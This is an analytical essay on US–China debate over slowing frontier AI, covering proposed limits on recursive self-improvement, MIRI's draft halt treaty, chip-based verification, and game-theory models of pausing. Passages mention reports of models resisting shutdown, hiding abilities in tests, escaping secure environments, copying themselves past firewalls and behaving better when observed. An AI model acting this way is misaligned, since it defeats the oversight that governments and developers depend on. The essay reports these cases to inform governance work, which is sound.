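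Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong, researchers at a Fujian centre for the study of Xi's thought, gave a more definite reason for speed in the *People's Daily* the next month. In *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* (Chen and Li, 2026), they wrote that AI was becoming a winner-takes-all business. Users find it hard to leave an ecosystem once it has formed, so a country that falls a step behind may find itself at the mercy of others. For example, a hospital that has built its software around one company's models may find it too expensive to switch, even if a rival later offers a better one.

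This is a good reason for a country not to slow down alone, but a weaker one against a joint slowdown. Even so, if everyone stopped training, companies could still sell their existing models, and those with the most popular ones could keep gaining customers while nobody could offer anything better. That might help American companies or the Chinese developers of cheap open models. Chen and Li did not discuss a joint slowdown, but they did warn that a loss of control could instantly wipe out the gains from speed.

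### The essays of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published new essays. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier AI Development* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay set out five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He also wanted a US safety body to have the power to block unsafe jumps in ability.

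His plan included a wait of 60 to 90 days, which reporters described differently. Faisal (2026) reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that companies would have to wait before deploying new capabilities. The Chinese commentary account Wuxian Yanjiusuo (无限研究所) reported in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) ("AI has started to 'improve itself'. Are we really finished?") that a company could not immediately use a new breakthrough model in self-improvement research. The Chinese version fits better with a speed limit on self-improvement, because a company that only had to delay deployment could still use the model privately to build its successor.

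Under that version, a 90-day wait would let a company use each new model to build the next at most about four times a year, however fast its research became. A 60-day wait would allow about six. With the 90-day wait, a company that normally took six months per model would need nine. If AI cut the development time to one month, the company would need four. The rule would therefore have the largest proportional effect when self-improvement was fastest. Engineers could keep working with older models during the wait, so overall progress would slow by less than these figures suggest.

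Altman proposed a series of rising limits on AI's intelligence. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Both men said their companies had already slowed down, in OpenAI's case "at a real competitive cost".

### The Hong Kong forum

Two days later, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which it organised with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. Xue Lan of Tsinghua moderated a panel that spent much of its time on recursive self-improvement. Kanchwala and Faisal both base their accounts on a report in the South China Morning Post.

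Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told the forum that "development is paramount". He did not want restrictions that would hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another" and thought regulators should focus on making systems trustworthy. He made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design or change their own goals without human involvement.

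Gong Ke, the executive director of a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He called AI a human-built engineering system, not an uncontrollable force of nature. His model was civil aviation, which still innovates under strict safety rules. He also wanted companies to be required to report incidents, and asked China and the United States to agree on which accidents to report through the channel they announced in September.

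Kanchwala and Faisal present these remarks as a rejection of the two essays. That is fair for Gong, whose comment about vested interests clearly referred to people like Amodei and Altman. Gao's quoted words do not mention either essay, and he might accept a narrow limit if he thought the reason was good enough. Xue did not reject anything in his reported remarks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, covered the forum in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026) ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"), which does not mention the argument and mostly quotes university leaders and a Hong Kong official on education, law and the city's role as a meeting place.

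In the reported remarks, no one accused the Americans of trying to keep China behind, as some Chinese experts had in September. Gong's suspicion was about personal and commercial interests. Huxiu had made this complaint more fully in its explainer, where it argued that only the leading companies can afford safety reviews, which keeps smaller rivals out. But it was equally suspicious of Nvidia, which sells the chips and plays down the danger. If vested interests make Amodei a poor judge of how fast AI should develop, they are also a problem with leaving the speed to the market, where Nvidia and its customers would set it.

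### Whether AI is improving itself yet

The panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. On 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind had told an interviewer that Google had it working internally, with one generation of AI helping to design, build and test the next.

Wuxian Yanjiusuo thought this was an exaggeration. By September, AI was making 91.3% of the code changes inside DeepMind. But only 11.9% of merge requests (sets of code changes submitted for inclusion) were "fully autonomous", meaning AI completed them with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The account concluded that people still had to guide or correct the other 88.1%.

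This reasonably describes DeepMind in September, but the share could rise quickly. According to inews24, AI completed 26% of research and development tasks in August with people only supervising, up from 1% in March. These figures are apparently for Anthropic.

The account makes a stronger argument about bottlenecks. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a job nobody can speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, including a three-month training run that nobody can shorten. If AI does the other nine months of work ten times as fast, the total falls to 3.9 months. Even if AI did that work instantly, development would still take three months, so it could never be more than four times as fast.

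New data centres also take years to build, and each improvement may need far more experiments than the last. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will improve ever faster without limit. But a better model might find a way to shorten training runs, and even a fourfold increase in speed would be a serious problem for regulators who need years to agree on a standard.

### What Gao's exception would cover

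Gao's exception overlaps only partly with a limit on recursive self-improvement. If a company's newest model wrote better training software for the next one, as instructed, Amodei's wait would apply because AI was helping to improve AI, but Gao's exception would not because the model had not exceeded its design or changed its goals. A warehouse robot that rewrote its own goals would fall under Gao's exception even if it never became more capable.

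*当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself"), a July 2026 article by a commentator at the Chinese business newspaper *Economic Observer*, proposed stricter rules as AI takes over more of its own development. The proposal makes it easier to see where the two differ. Gao has not discussed it, so the last column is an inference from his two criteria.

| Level | Proposed rule | Gao's exception |
|---|---|---|
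| 1. Ordinary help with research | No extra limits | No |
| 2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and stored logs | No |
| 3. Forming hypotheses and changing a system's structure | Limited resources and permissions; outside tests | Perhaps, if the changes go beyond the design |
| 4. Doing most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits | Not if developers built it for this |
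| 5. Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; international assessment of all experiments | Probably, unless it counts as working as designed |

The scope of Gao's exception depends on what counts as the original design. Developers choose a model's structure and training but don't specify every ability it will have, and some abilities surprise them. If any unplanned ability counts as going beyond the design, the exception could cover nearly every frontier model. If a system must instead go beyond its developers' stated purpose, a company could avoid the exception by saying its system was meant to improve itself.

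The criterion about goals has a similar gap, because a model that trained a successor with different goals would not have changed its own. The red lines that scientists drew up in Beijing in 2024 cover this case by including the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability. The *Economic Observer* commentator would instead divide the process so that no single system could propose a change, carry it out and judge the result, and would require people to approve every major change.

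These rules would slow self-improvement even when everything was going well, and Gao might see that as holding AI back because of "one concern or another". They could also slow safety research. Huxiu's explainer describes an experiment in which Anthropic used its model Claude to improve the safety of other models, bringing their scores close to those of a released version in about 60 hours. A limit on self-improvement would probably need an exemption for such work, but companies might then relabel other research as safety work.

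### Regulating AI like aircraft

Gong's comparison with aviation allows for more interruption than his remarks about markets suggest. A new type of airliner cannot carry paying passengers until a regulator has approved the design, and regulators can also ground an aircraft already in service. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019. The American regulator did the same two days later and did not let it fly again until November 2020. An equivalent rule for AI would take a dangerous model out of use until its developer had fixed it, much like the red lines that Chinese scientists had already signed.

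Mandatory reports would also be useful, especially for near misses. If a firewall stopped an AI agent from copying itself to an outside server, a report would let other companies check whether their own agents would try the same thing, before any agent succeeded.

The comparison works less well for failures that spread. One plane crash does not cause others, but an escaped AI agent could copy itself or attack other systems while investigators were still working out what had happened. The worst case might leave nobody able to investigate, which was also a problem with Liang Zheng's airbag example in 2023. Aircraft are also easier to inspect, because some AI models behave better when they are being observed.

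AI also changes faster than aircraft. Airliners stay in service for decades, so engineers can collect evidence from millions of flights. Chen and Li wrote that the time between versions of the best AI models had shrunk from months to weeks. If companies replaced their models every two months, a year-long investigation would produce findings about a model six generations old. Some lessons would carry over, but regulators could not assume that the newest model would fail in the same way.

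The *Economic Observer* commentator made a related point by comparing AI risks to floodwater. People can keep building a dam higher, but only if the water rises slowly enough. Recursive self-improvement could make risks grow faster than people can respond, while automation makes them harder to notice.

Gong is right that people build AI and that it is not a force of nature. But people can lose control of what they build, as they did with the nuclear reactor at Chernobyl. His point also supports the case for a slowdown, because if people can choose how to build AI, they can also choose how fast to build it.

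### Crossing a limit without knowing it

Xue warned the panel that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. He had also discussed AI's risks for a Chinese audience that summer, in a *People's Daily* interview that Pekingnology (2026) translated.

If Xue is right, a rule that applies only after a system has misbehaved will sometimes come too late. Gao's exception may allow earlier action, since he referred to systems that *could* exceed their design, but somebody would still have to predict which systems could do so.

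Testing can help with this, but it may not be enough when a single failure would be disastrous. Suppose tests catch 90% of the models that can cross a limit, and companies build ten such models. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That might be tolerable if the worst result is bad legal advice, but not if a missed model could spread across the internet.

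Regulators could leave a safety margin by acting when a model is close to a limit, as Xue and other scientists recommended in Venice in 2024. Regulators could also use rules that do not require a prediction about each model, such as Amodei's wait, which would apply to a breakthrough model even if nobody suspected a problem. But the extra 60 to 90 days would be of little use unless researchers had tests that could find the problem in that time.

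Xue's warning is hard to reconcile with Gong's view that the pace should depend on evidence, because the most important evidence about a new model may not exist until a company has trained it. However, Xue did not call for a slowdown in his reported remarks.

### Jiang Yuhao's doubts about superintelligence

Gao's case for development depends on better AI bringing large benefits. Jiang Yuhao, writing in the Chinese policy journal *Cultural Aspect*, was doubtful about American promises of such benefits. After President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, Jiang replied that a new name would not solve the technology's economic problems, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

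Jiang argued that enormous spending on AI had done little for productivity outside the technology industry, especially in the United States. He cited United Nations reports that the gains were concentrated among data-centre operators and software developers. This might change, because businesses often need years to reorganise around a new technology. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

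He also relied on Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know how to do many things they cannot fully explain. An experienced machinist may hear that a cutting tool is wearing out but be unable to write down a rule for detecting it. Jiang therefore thought that current AI could handle only explicit, repetitive tasks, such as editing documents and summarising meetings, and could not master complex physical work. This view was already out of date. AI was writing most of the code at leading laboratories, and Chen and Li had described intelligent robots working on production lines and inspecting sites high above ground and underground.

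Jiang's last complaint was that a few large companies control innovation because they own most of the computing power and influence academic research and government policy. Citing the economist Daron Acemoglu, he argued that the pursuit of profit leads these companies to favour replacing and monitoring workers over helping them do their jobs better. Jiang wanted open-source models, public computing facilities and tools designed around workers. He thought China's "AI Plus" programme, which spreads AI through the economy, could let small firms adapt models to their own trades without paying for expensive proprietary systems.

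This affects what "development is paramount" should mean. The Chinese word for development, *fazhan* (发展), can refer to technical progress or to economic growth. Jiang's argument, like Lu Chuanying's account of Chinese policy in June, implies that a limit on the most powerful new models would do China relatively little harm. Gao's principle would then be a better argument for spreading AI than for training ever larger systems. Jiang did not draw this conclusion, and ChinaTechNews reports no comment by him on a pause.

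AI can be dangerous even if his doubts about its effect on productivity are justified. Qing Yuan wrote that criminals had used AI for automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026.

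## Whether China would join a halt that could be verified

The advisers who spoke in Hong Kong were answering Americans who wanted to slow AI down. Neither government has publicly offered the other a joint halt verified by inspectors, so Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" is untested. We can still make an informed guess from what such a halt would require of China and what Chinese officials have said about the danger.

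MIRI, an American institute that favours a halt, has published the fullest plan for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles. The treaty is meant to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

### What the draft treaty would require of China

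The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. Each could also veto the technical staff's decisions. China would therefore have the same formal power as the United States.

The main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
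| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only listed methods allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ | Not allowed, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of existing models, above 10²³ | Not allowed |

Chinese companies have already passed these limits. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the proposed maximum. DeepSeek could keep running the model, but it could give it only about 3% more training and could not build a successor on the same scale.

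Leading companies in both countries are above the limit, so they would all stop at the same time, and the best Chinese models would stay behind the best American ones. The lock-in argument, a poor objection to the 2023 pause letter, is a much better objection to this proposal. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, presumably because the United States could no longer extend that lead.

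China would also have to declare its chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a building that inspectors could visit. Each country would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the first training limit and two years to reach the level at which training is banned, so cheating with a smaller group would be very slow.

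A company that wanted to do a medium-sized training run would have to show its code and data to the coalition's staff. American and Chinese inspectors would both be at the site, and either could refuse permission, even for a run in the other's country.

A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Requiring consensus would make the inspections easier for Beijing to accept but much less useful. However, a veto would look suspicious, and both countries' intelligence agencies would keep watching.

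The rules on chips might hurt China the most. They would restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them, and the council could cap yearly production. China is trying to build its own chip industry because the United States restricts what it can buy. Under the draft, members could normally sell each other AI chips, which would undo much of the American policy. But sales of chip-making equipment would need the council's agreement, so Washington could still block them, leaving China able to buy good chips without learning to make them.

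Beijing would probably object most strongly to the article on enforcement. Members would start with sanctions against anyone trying to build superintelligence, but as a last resort they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. Other members would agree not to treat such an attack as a provocation. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. China condemned the American strikes, and it would be hard to persuade to sign a text that could authorise an attack on its own data centres. The drafters admit that a treaty could leave this threat unstated, as similar agreements often do.

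Taiwan is another difficulty. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors in AI chips, but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not accept it as a separate member. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the rules without signing them. Taiwan already does this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

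It is also unclear how the halt would end. *A bilateral AI pause?*, a March 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes former White House AI adviser Dean Ball asking what would happen if one country thought the conditions for ending a pause had been met and the other did not. Under the draft, the halt would continue. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. China could remain behind the United States with no acceptable way to leave, and American officials might fear that China would refuse to lift the limits.

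### How inspectors could check a halt

One of the drafters had already co-written *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study of how the two countries might check on each other. It assumes that either government might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would have to count existing chips in person and install cameras to make sure nobody moved them. Chips smuggled into China would be especially hard to find, because their owners have already hidden them from American officials.

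A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. But a government might extract the chip's secret key and send the replies from another machine. Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version was at least two years away.

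Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing, and one way is to account for their time. On the draft treaty's figures, a forbidden training run takes about 11,700 chip-days, the equivalent of 11,700 H100s working for one day. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 90,000 chip-days in a 90-day period, so its owner would have to show that at least 87% of that time went on permitted work. The owner of 100,000 chips would have to account for at least 99.87%. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work to check the records, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted with their secrets.

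A simpler method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out very little. With slow enough connections, a data centre could still serve its users but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code, which might appeal to a Chinese government worried about espionage.

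The biggest weakness is that a country could divide a training run between many small sites. It might use 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each instead of one with 100,000. Each would need about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of ordinary data centres already use more. Satellites and electricity records might not reveal them, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for suspicious buildings.

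They also describe a future in which the United States is the main country inspected. An American company builds an AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the AI to build superintelligence and threatens war. To avoid it, the two governments agree that China may check that American development is going slowly. In return for keeping the peace, China might also get access to older American models or a share of the economic gains.

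Scher and Thiergart set this story in early 2026 and did not offer it as a prediction. But it is a useful answer to the fear that verification would mostly let Americans spy on China. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, as one recent estimate suggests, most of the chips to inspect would be American, so Chinese inspectors would have more to look at than American inspectors would. China might still worry more about what a single inspector could learn.

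### When a halt serves a country's own interest

Opponents of a halt often say that each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that this depends on how bad it would be to lose control of AI. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

In their model, two countries each choose whether to pause or race. One of them eventually wins, and the country that is ahead has the better chance. Racing against a paused rival improves a country's chances, but if the racing country wins, there is a 15% risk that it loses control. The payoffs are:

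- 1 for winning safely;
- 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage;
- −C for both countries if the winner loses control.

Suppose the two countries are equally strong and the loser gets nothing, so W is 1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance rises to about 82%. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, so the country should race. If a catastrophe is twice as bad (C = 2), racing is worth 0.45, so the country should pause.

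More generally, a country does at least as well by pausing alongside its rival if

C ≥ W × q × (1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

Here q is the country's chance of losing if both pause, and s is the 85% chance that a winner that raced stays in control. B measures how much racing helps, and is 1.5 in this example. The formula and a similar one for a rival that races give the thresholds below. The gap between the countries has no natural unit, so the second column expresses it as the leader's chance of winning if both pause.

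| Gap | Leader's chance | C needed for leader to pause if follower does | C needed for follower to pause if leader does | C needed for leader to pause even if follower races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Any | 3.56 | 1.35 |

In this model, a country that is behind has to fear a catastrophe more before it will stop, because it is likely to lose if both sides pause but has a chance to overtake if it keeps racing. As China catches up, the level of fear needed to persuade it to stop falls from 3.56 to 1.59, while the level needed to persuade the United States rises.

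Sharing the benefits of AI would also help. If the loser still got half as much as the winner, the follower's threshold at a gap of 0.1 would fall from 2.79 to 0.89. Terms like the open models and help for poorer countries that some Chinese scholars have asked for might make a halt more attractive to Beijing, though those scholars were not writing about a halt. However, the winner could break its promise to share once it had superintelligence.

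Inspection matters most when each country would stop only if the other did. If the countries are equal and C is 2, neither gains by breaking a joint pause or by stopping alone, so they could end up racing even though both would prefer a joint pause. Reliable inspectors could solve this problem, but they could not persuade a country that would rather keep racing while its rival paused.

Nobody knows what value C would have for Chinese leaders. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, but most of their evidence is Western, including American polls and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Their model assumes that somebody wins even if both countries pause, so it describes a temporary delay better than a halt lasting decades, during which China might expect to close the gap in other ways.

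### Why a halt becomes harder to police

Inspection would also have to improve over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind it that agree to stop improving their AI. If the follower secretly resumes while the leader remains stopped, it needs 12 months to catch up. It needs more than six because about 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

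Both countries keep adding chips during the halt to serve customers and study safety. In Gan's example, each country's compute doubles every six months, so after a year a secret project can have four times as many chips. Because research has diminishing returns, this only doubles the speed of the project's own work, but it still shortens the time needed to catch up to 8.6 months. The gap between the countries' models has not changed, but the leader has less time to discover the project and respond.

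Gan then asks how reliably inspectors must detect secret projects to deter cheating. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret project is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. If inspectors discover a project in time, the other country restarts and both race, so a project with a probability *p* of timely discovery is worth 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*). This is less than 2.5 when *p* is above about 32%, so inspectors can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. But reaching 32% takes more effort as the time available gets shorter, and eventually the burden of inspections outweighs the benefit of the agreement.

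| Months into the halt | Months a secret project needs | Value of cooperation after paying for inspection | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

In this example the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. A country that needs two months to restart its own program can rely on the agreement for only 10.9 months. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these periods are not forecasts. But they are far shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind. A long halt would need cheaper inspection or slower growth in compute.

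Better algorithms would add to the problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years 600 chips could do what had taken about 16,000. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research as well as training, and let American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers in each other's countries.

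Gan's results suggest that a stronger China may not be easier to bring into a halt. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original cost of inspection no agreement is worthwhile. China's position in late 2026 may therefore be fairly favourable for a halt. Its models are close behind the leader's, which gives it something to protect, and it is far behind in chips, which would slow a secret project.

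But this gives Americans a safety argument for export controls, which Chinese scholars see as the main evidence of bad faith. A cap on chip production has the same drawback. It would prevent a secret project from getting faster by adding compute, but it would also make the American advantage in chips permanent. Beijing might be more willing to accept a halt on models than the chip limits that would make it last.

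Fear of AI can make an agreement harder to enforce. Gan finds that if a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, a country that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than restart its own program, so the threat to restart does not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for that threat to be credible.

### What Chinese officials have said

MIRI has collected the official statements most encouraging to supporters of a halt. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments" and compared AI to a runaway horse. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore.

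The most technical warning came in September 2026 from TC260, the committee that writes China's main cybersecurity and AI standards. It said AI was showing signs of recursive self-improvement and that people should watch whether its speed and direction could go beyond human control. It also discussed reports of models resisting shutdown, hiding their abilities in tests and escaping from secure environments. Chinese companies have to take this committee more seriously than an ambassador's speech, because regulators can turn its standards into requirements.

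Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 carries the most political weight. He warned about loss of control and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls the warning his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. She is not sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", a word that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. But Xi also distinguished risks that arise inside AI systems from those that follow from their use, which may mean he was thinking about unpredictable models.

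Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group suggests in the same forum that Chinese officials saw the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while their own models were weak, and that they have more reason to talk about it now that Chinese companies are near the frontier. This fits Roussel and colleagues' result that a follower becomes more willing to stop as it catches up. Lu also offers a less hopeful explanation, that China wants to look like a responsible leader to other countries. She notes that China still makes only modest demands of the companies that build the underlying models.

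None of these officials endorsed a halt. Zhang Jun's "stop button" comes closest, but he mentioned it while discussing how to test AI throughout its life. He probably meant that people should be able to switch off a dangerous system, which is much closer to a red line than to a ban on training. MIRI chose the statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they do not represent everything Chinese officials say about AI. Xi used the same speech to recommit China to open-source AI, which would make a stop button harder to use.

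The dialogue and incident channel from the Trump–Xi talks are a better test of whether China would join a halt than speeches are, because both governments had to agree to them. By early December, neither government had published any limit on AI training as a result.

Scher and colleagues describe a series of steps towards their treaty, which makes it easier to judge how far the talks have got:

1. The two presidents rule out certain uses of AI, including being the first to use it for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems.
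2. Officials set up secure communications, exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and give advance notice of large training runs.
3. The governments negotiate limits and try out methods of inspection.
4. The full treaty takes effect.

The incident channel is a small part of the second step. Advance notice of training runs would be a useful next request because it would not restrict anyone. But China would have to reveal roughly how much compute its companies were using and when a new model might appear. If Beijing refused even that, it would be very unlikely to accept American inspectors. If it agreed, the two governments would have a list of training runs that they could later limit.

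### Inspection and sovereignty

The Chinese experts who signed the Dialogues' statements on red lines supported verification in general terms. But a government could itself do much of the monitoring they asked for, and even the international audit they proposed would have been far less intrusive than sending foreigners into a country's data centres.

Other Chinese advisers want much narrower limits. Gao Wen's exception depends on what a particular system could do, while the draft treaty would stop large training runs whatever the system was for.

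Military data centres would be a particular problem for a halt, as Sun Chenghao's doubts about military openness suggest. Scher and colleagues would allow sensitive sites to use more automatic monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. Both armed forces would probably insist on something like this. But it could leave the weakest inspections at secret military data centres, which are a natural place to hide a forbidden training run.

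China's arms-control record is mixed evidence on whether it would join a verifiable halt. China has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 and lets international inspectors into its chemical plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects some of its civilian nuclear facilities, though China chooses which ones to offer. But China has never accepted limits on the number of its nuclear weapons or let foreigners inspect them. In July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

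There is a precedent for letting inspectors in if Chinese leaders see a frontier AI laboratory as something like a chemical plant, but the precedents are much worse if they see it as part of the country's strategic forces. American officials would face the same choice, and they too might find it easier to inspect a foreign data centre than to open one of their own to inspectors. The suspension in 2024 also suggests that a halt could break down over a dispute unrelated to AI.

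Secret projects may be hard to discover without whistleblowers, but the Chinese government controls information tightly and would probably also oppose the draft treaty's protection for them. Members would have to offer asylum to people who reported secret projects, and to their families. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a hidden data centre could therefore move abroad legally, and Beijing would have promised not to punish anyone for it.

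### Whether Chinese regulators could enforce a halt

A common objection is that China could not be trusted to enforce a halt because its regulators answer to the government and the Communist Party, which also want Chinese AI companies to succeed. A regulator who found a forbidden training run at a favoured company might be pressured to ignore it. Local officials could be an even bigger problem, since they want the investment and prestige that an AI company brings to their city.

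When Beijing ordered cities to clean up their air in the 2010s, some local governments protected their factories by falsifying measurements or delaying enforcement. The central government got better results after sending its own inspectors. Local officials might similarly protect an AI laboratory, for example by warning it before an inspection.

The Chinese state can nevertheless be strict with companies when its leaders want to be. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock-market launch of Ant Group, a huge financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The government can also keep a chatbot off the market because of its political answers, and it could similarly order a handful of companies to stop large training runs.

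China's ban on Bitcoin mining gives some idea of how well Beijing could enforce a halt. Like AI training, mining uses buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. After Beijing banned it in 2021, the large known mines closed or moved abroad within months. By early 2022, however, about a fifth of the world's mining appeared to be in China again, much of it hidden. A halt to AI training should be easier to enforce because it would involve fewer companies and much more expensive chips, but the return of mining suggests that an order from Beijing would not be enough without continuing checks.

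The lack of independent regulators therefore matters most when the central government wants to comply and someone below it does not. Foreign inspectors could help Beijing then, because local officials would find it harder to pressure them. If Chinese leaders themselves decided to cheat, even an independent regulator could do little to stop them, and other countries would have to rely on inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. China would need the same protection in case an American president decided to cheat.
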